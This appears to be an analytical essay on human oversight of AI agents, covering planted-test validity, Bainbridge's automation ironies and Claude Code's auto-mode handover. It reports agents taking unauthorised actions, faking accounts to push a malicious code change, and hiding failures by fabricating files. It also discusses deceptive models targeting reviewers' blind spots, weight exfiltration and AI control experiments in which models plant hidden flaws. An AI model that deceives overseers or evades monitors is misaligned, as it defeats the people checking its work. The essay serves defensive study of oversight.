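Airport security provides the best evidence on whether planted tests predict real performance. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of results from a European airport. The first covered four years in which screeners saw planted threat images about 1.2 million times. The second came from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who caught more of the planted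 images tended to catch more of the real items.

But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners knew that the software was testing them. A lab whose analysts catch 90% of planted cases should therefore expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones. It could get a more realistic figure by having its security staff run unannounced exercises with a real but harmless agent.

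The airport data also show that 29 cases reveal little about any one person. Buser and colleagues initially needed about 100 planted images per screener for a rough comparison between individuals, and they recommend more before a result affects anyone's job. At one case per shift, 100 cases would take an analyst about five months. The lab should use the test to judge its oversight arrangements, not to decide which analysts to dismiss.

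### When the results expire

A passing result applies only to the model, screen and workload that the lab tested. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects its staff to check for a new validation when a change alters operators' tasks, makes those tasks more demanding, or affects screens and procedures in ways that might degrade performance. Minor changes may not need one. By that standard, a lab would need to repeat its test after moving the agent's explanation to the top of the alert screen, but not after changing the typeface.

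A new model needs a new test because it may make different mistakes or explain them more persuasively. Analysts who learned to spot the old model's clumsy deletions may not recognise a subtler change to a permissions file. Ideally, the lab should run the test before its staff start using the new model, because the monitoring software will be out of date then too.

The alert rate matters even if the model and screen stay the same. If alerts double and the staff does not, analysts have 90 seconds for each one instead of three minutes. A safer model can also make analysts less reliable. If a new model took one dangerous action a day instead of ten, each analyst would see a real alert about once in ten shifts and would probably miss a larger share of them. Repeating the 29-case test at that rate would take nine analysts about a month.

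Between full tests, the lab could keep planting occasional cases in the live queue and check whether reviewers catch a smaller share of them over time. It would have to keep replacing the cases, because reviewers might learn to recognize them. At the airport, screeners caught more and more of the planted images over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognize the images.

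### The student who noticed a malicious change

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with several AI models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, then invented people to argue for it. The project's maintainer refused the change.

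AISI credits human review, but the maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Reuters (2026) found that Demir had come across the change while looking for projects that would improve his CV. He posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied that the code was harmless, and Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). This confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer closed the request.

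Demir's check was careful and another reviewer could repeat it, but it was luck that he was there to make it. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have refused the change without his warning. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

One catch in one attempt is also very weak statistical evidence. Reviewers who stopped only 5% of malicious changes would produce that result one time in 20, so with 95% confidence it rules out only detection rates below 5%. The agent's deceptive emails to developers also failed, but this adds little evidence of vigilance because they may have failed only because nobody opened them. AISI could learn more from the incident by finding out, for each attempt, whether the target noticed something wrong, ignored the message or never saw it.

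Repeating the attack safely would give better evidence. With the agreement of 29 projects, researchers could submit a disguised but harmless version of the change to each one at a time the maintainers did not expect. Fake accounts would vouch for it, and no outsider would warn the maintainers. If all 29 projects refused the change, the catch in July would look like the normal result of their review. If ten approved it, Demir probably made the difference. Records of ordinary work could also show whether maintainers routinely run outsiders' code in an isolated environment before accepting it. If they do, their protection depends less on someone becoming suspicious.

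AISI's staff were overseeing the agents as well. Their general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, after an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the unauthorised behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, so a drill that began with the alert would have given staff an excellent score but would not have covered the three days before it. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

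## Do these methods still help when AI does the checking or outmatches the checker?

Human factors methods still help when software does most of the checking, because people then handle the cases the software can't settle. They help much less when a model deliberately misleads its reviewers or does work they can't understand.

### The case against investing in human overseers

A lab with a fixed safety budget might spend none of it on better screens for its analysts. Auto mode's classifier already catches far more dangerous commands than people do, and it is easier to improve. In a two-week pilot described by Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had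 missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Nobody appears to have shown that a few weeks of training improves people's answers to permission prompts as much.

Agents also act faster than people can read, and they don't always report honestly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid their failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. These problems may get worse as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It had already interviewed 25 experts for a report on how oversight could deteriorate, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The human factors researcher Gemma Read thought many of her field's traditional concepts could become redundant if AI became superintelligent.

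Spending on human oversight could do harm. Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people largely could not do this. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), he also warned that such policies can legitimise flawed systems and create a false sense of security. A lab might similarly release a riskier model because someone is nominally watching it.

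This is a persuasive case against having people approve routine actions one at a time. It is weaker against other kinds of human oversight, because someone still has to decide what the software may block, investigate what it flags and take over when it gets stuck.

### Bainbridge's reply

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge answered an earlier version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mostly about industrial plants. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them whatever tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Automation takes away the easy parts of the job and can make the hard parts harder.

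An operator usually takes over from a machine because something has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. But an operator who has spent months watching the machine has had little practice. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Today's code reviewers mostly learned by writing code, and their successors may write much less of it.

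The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who responds to an alarm has to act before building up that knowledge.

Bainbridge thought that people who monitored a computer's decisions could have an "impossible task". If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the person and the computer disagree. A person also can't check in real time that a fast computer is following its rules. Her argument therefore supports automated checking of routine actions, but it doesn't imply that a lab can stop investing in people. She suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

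### Do people lose the skills they need?

Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument, but researchers have since tested parts of it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites studies of skill loss in airline pilots and endoscopists.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann were less reassuring about manual control, reporting in 2016 that recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely pilots flew than total flying experience.

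The doctors in the endoscopy study were searching for abnormalities, which is closer to reviewing alerts. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

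None of these studies covers people who oversee AI agents, and different overseers would lose different skills. An analyst who investigates alerts all day is practising how to investigate, even if they rarely write code. A programmer who lets an agent run for hours may get little practice at investigating or coding. A lab should first work out which skills a person needs to take over, then test whether those skills are fading.

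### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that the more work automation does, the worse people will cope when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested it in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload when it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse and had poorer situation awareness. The damage seemed most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing what to do, and coding agents are well past that point.

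The critics' main objection was that most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone else, and only two of those four tested professionals on tasks close to their own jobs. One of those two, a study of air traffic controllers, found no effect of automation on any of six measures.

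In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator, using a computer system that helped the crews carry out procedures. More automation did not worsen the crews' response to failures, and their situation awareness improved.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, conceded that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. But they noted that in the nuclear experiment a valve failed while the computer system kept working. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

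The objection about the valve is a good one. A working assistant should help people deal with a broken valve, so the nuclear study can't show what happens when the assistant itself is wrong. But the 2014 results may not apply to experts, especially those who regularly practise for emergencies, as nuclear crews do. The evidence is better for predicting how casual users of a coding agent will behave than how a lab's trained analysts will.

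Adding a simpler aid may not solve the problem. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people doing simulated air traffic control with both advanced automation and a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft. The results suggested that the highlighting could help people when the advanced automation failed. If the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A coding tool that highlights risky lines could have the same drawback if it misses the same problems as the classifier.

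### When Claude Code hands control back

Claude Code's auto mode creates the kind of handover that worried Bainbridge. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user may have approved nothing for hours and must start making decisions just when the work has become difficult.

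Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the classifier made random errors at the 0.4% rate in Anthropic's earlier figures, it would wrongly block all of three particular safe actions about once in 16 million times. More likely, the agent keeps trying something dangerous, or the classifier has misinterpreted the task. For example, it might keep blocking deletions from a database because it has no information that the database is a disposable copy. The user probably knows this, so it makes sense to ask them.

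Twenty blocks in a session are harder to interpret. At the same error rate, they would occur by chance after about 5,000 safe actions, so a very long session could return to manual approval even if nothing was wrong. Users who often saw this happen might start clicking through the prompts again.

The handover also happens only when the classifier detects a problem. If it allows a dangerous command, it doesn't call the user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes undetected failures like this from those that people notice too late to stop and those in which people try to regain control but can't. A better handover would help mainly with the last two.

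Users of Claude Code have an advantage over pilots, who can't pause an aircraft while they work out what is happening. A coding agent waiting for approval can usually wait while the user spends ten minutes reading what it has done, unless it has left a database half moved or started other processes that are still running.

Anthropic has not reported how often sessions return to manual approval, or how well people then perform. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but a single block doesn't return a session to manual approval. Anthropic could repeat its experiment with testers who start in auto mode, and plant the dangerous command just after they regain control. Testers might be more alert because something has visibly gone wrong, or confused because they haven't followed the work. If they did no better than the testers who caught 13.6%,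 the return to manual approval would give people responsibility without adding much protection.

### Does oversight make people worse at it?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who use AI heavily get less practice at the critical thinking they need to supervise it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve fluent, confident plans without checking them. If the developer treats those approvals as a sign of good work, training could teach the model to write plans that are easy to approve and hard to question.

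Mitchell and colleagues haven't shown that this loop occurs, and most of their evidence comes from other people's research on related problems. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but that doesn't show that an analyst misses more alerts. Their evidence that oversight has become tedious includes a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment. They also treat using AI and overseeing it as nearly the same activity, which is reasonable for a programmer answering permission prompts but less so for a full-time analyst.

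Their proposals are more useful than their slogan. They sort them into six groups, and earlier research provides some evidence on most of them:

| Type of proposal | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making people think first | The reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's | Such designs reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' research |
| Choosing which decisions need a person | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Claude Code users reject plans more often than single actions, but in Yan's experiment fewer prompts did not make people more careful |
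| Monitoring the reviewer | The employer plants known errors | Planted targets improved letter searches, mostly for similar targets |
| Training | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI | The pilot studies suggest that practice matters, but did not involve AI agents |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Breaks helped in Mackworth's clock test, but mammogram readers' detection held up without them |
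| Designing the role | Reviewers don't benefit from approving the work | Mitchell and colleagues offer no direct test with AI agents |

Nobody has tested the whole set together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, but some could conflict. For example, if a lab made each review slower without hiring more reviewers, the queue would grow and the reviewers would get more tired.

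Two of Mitchell and colleagues' ideas for monitoring are new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, since a reviewer who no longer asks questions may not be reviewing at all. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Both would be fairly easy to try with existing logs. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people might learn to satisfy the measure. For example, an analyst could request a file on every alert without reading any of the files.

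Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that training on people's preferences can't be relied on to fix poor oversight, because people often prefer agreeable and confident answers that make them less sceptical. This is a good argument against treating user approval as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that people will always be needed. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim mostly on the lack of any demonstrated alternative.

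### What carries over to AI agents

Handover design still works well here because it gives the reviewer missing information, whatever caused the problem. When auto mode returns control, the screen could show what the user originally asked for, which actions the classifier blocked, what has changed since the user last looked, and whether anything will break if the agent stays stopped. Software should take this information from the logs where possible, because the agent's summary could be wrong or misleading.

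Methods for maintaining operators' skills also apply to analysts who oversee AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them a simulator if that wasn't practical. Analysts could spend an hour a week investigating old incidents without an AI assistant. Bainbridge also recommended teaching general strategies as well as responses to known faults, since nobody can rehearse a fault they haven't thought of. For an analyst, one such strategy is to suspend the agent and revoke its access before trying to understand what it did.

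Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to deliberately make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted alerts largely avoid this problem if the lab tells analysts afterwards which ones were tests, because the monitoring software hasn't failed. But an analyst who suspects that every serious alert is a test might respond more slowly to a real one.

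Limits set in advance are probably the most valuable of these methods, because they don't require anyone to react in time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it was simple and cheap. She thought designers shouldn't build a process that could fail within seconds if they couldn't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. A lab could apply the same rule to an agent that might copy its own weights to an outside server.

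Anthropic's auto mode has limits of this kind, called hard denies. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also add their own rules. But the classifier still has to detect that a command sends data out. An environment with no network connection gives stronger protection because it doesn't depend on detection.

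### When the model deceives its reviewers

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A broken pump may be hard to diagnose, but unlike a deceptive model, it doesn't try to hide its faults. Such concealment undermines several human factors methods.

Planted tests are one example. Suppose analysts catch 95% of the planted deletions, 95% of the leaks and 50% of the changes to permissions, which averages 80% if there are equal numbers of each. Ordinary mistakes might be spread across all three, but a deceptive model that knew the analysts' weakness could change only permissions, and they would catch only half of those changes. For such a model, the lab should judge its oversight by the worst result rather than the average.

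A good track record is also less reassuring. If an agent takes 1,000 actions without a failure, we can usually say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. This estimate is valid only if the next action resembles the previous thousand. It would not hold for a model that behaved well until it had something important to gain by misbehaving, and a reviewer who based their trust on that model's record would trust it too much.

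Reviewers can miss a model's defects even when the model isn't deceptive. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. These people ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though they found defects much more often in some than in others. Visible failures could make them look more closely, but the effect didn't always last. They were paying attention but needed to know which test to run, so breaks or a lower workload would probably not have solved the problem.

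Some tools could supply that test, but the gap may eventually become too wide. If a reviewer can't tell good work from bad even with unlimited time, no screen or shift pattern will help. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For a lab, that could mean giving up some performance to keep a model's work checkable. The AI Security Institute's December finding suggests that models' work is becoming harder to check.

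### What fraud and security screening add

People who investigate fraud or screen baggage already expect someone to be hiding something. Airports test screeners with real prohibited items, and a lab can similarly ask a red team or another model to design attacks that its own analysts are likely to miss.

Since 1996 the US Federal Reserve has advised banks to require employees in sensitive positions to be away for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Many frauds need constant attention to stay hidden, and a replacement may notice what the regular employee was covering up. A lab could similarly give an agent's unfinished project to a different model from time to time, without the first agent's notes, and have a person investigate any discrepancies.

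Banks also avoid letting one employee both make a payment and approve it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose separating reviewers from people who benefit from approval. They also suggest checking agents' accounts of their work against the raw logs, much as an auditor compares a company's books with its bank statements. But separating roles does little if the agent and its monitor are copies of the same model, because they may share blind spots or cooperate.

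Random audits work best against repeated misconduct. Suppose a lab audits 5% of an agent's actions and its auditors recognise 60% of the harmful ones. Each harmful action then has a 3% chance of discovery. Over 50 harmful actions, the lab would have a 78% chance of catching the agent at least once (1 − 0.97^50). The lab would need to block a single catastrophic action in advance, because audits would miss it 97% of the time.

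Research on AI control, which seeks safeguards that work even if a model tries to defeat them, already uses some of these ideas. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had a strong model try to slip hidden flaws into code, while a weaker but more trusted model flagged suspicious work for a limited number of human audits. This uses little human time, but its safety still depends on how often auditors recognise flaws that a capable model has tried to hide. A lab could measure this with a validation test in which another model writes cases with planted flaws and keeps the ones auditors miss for the next round.
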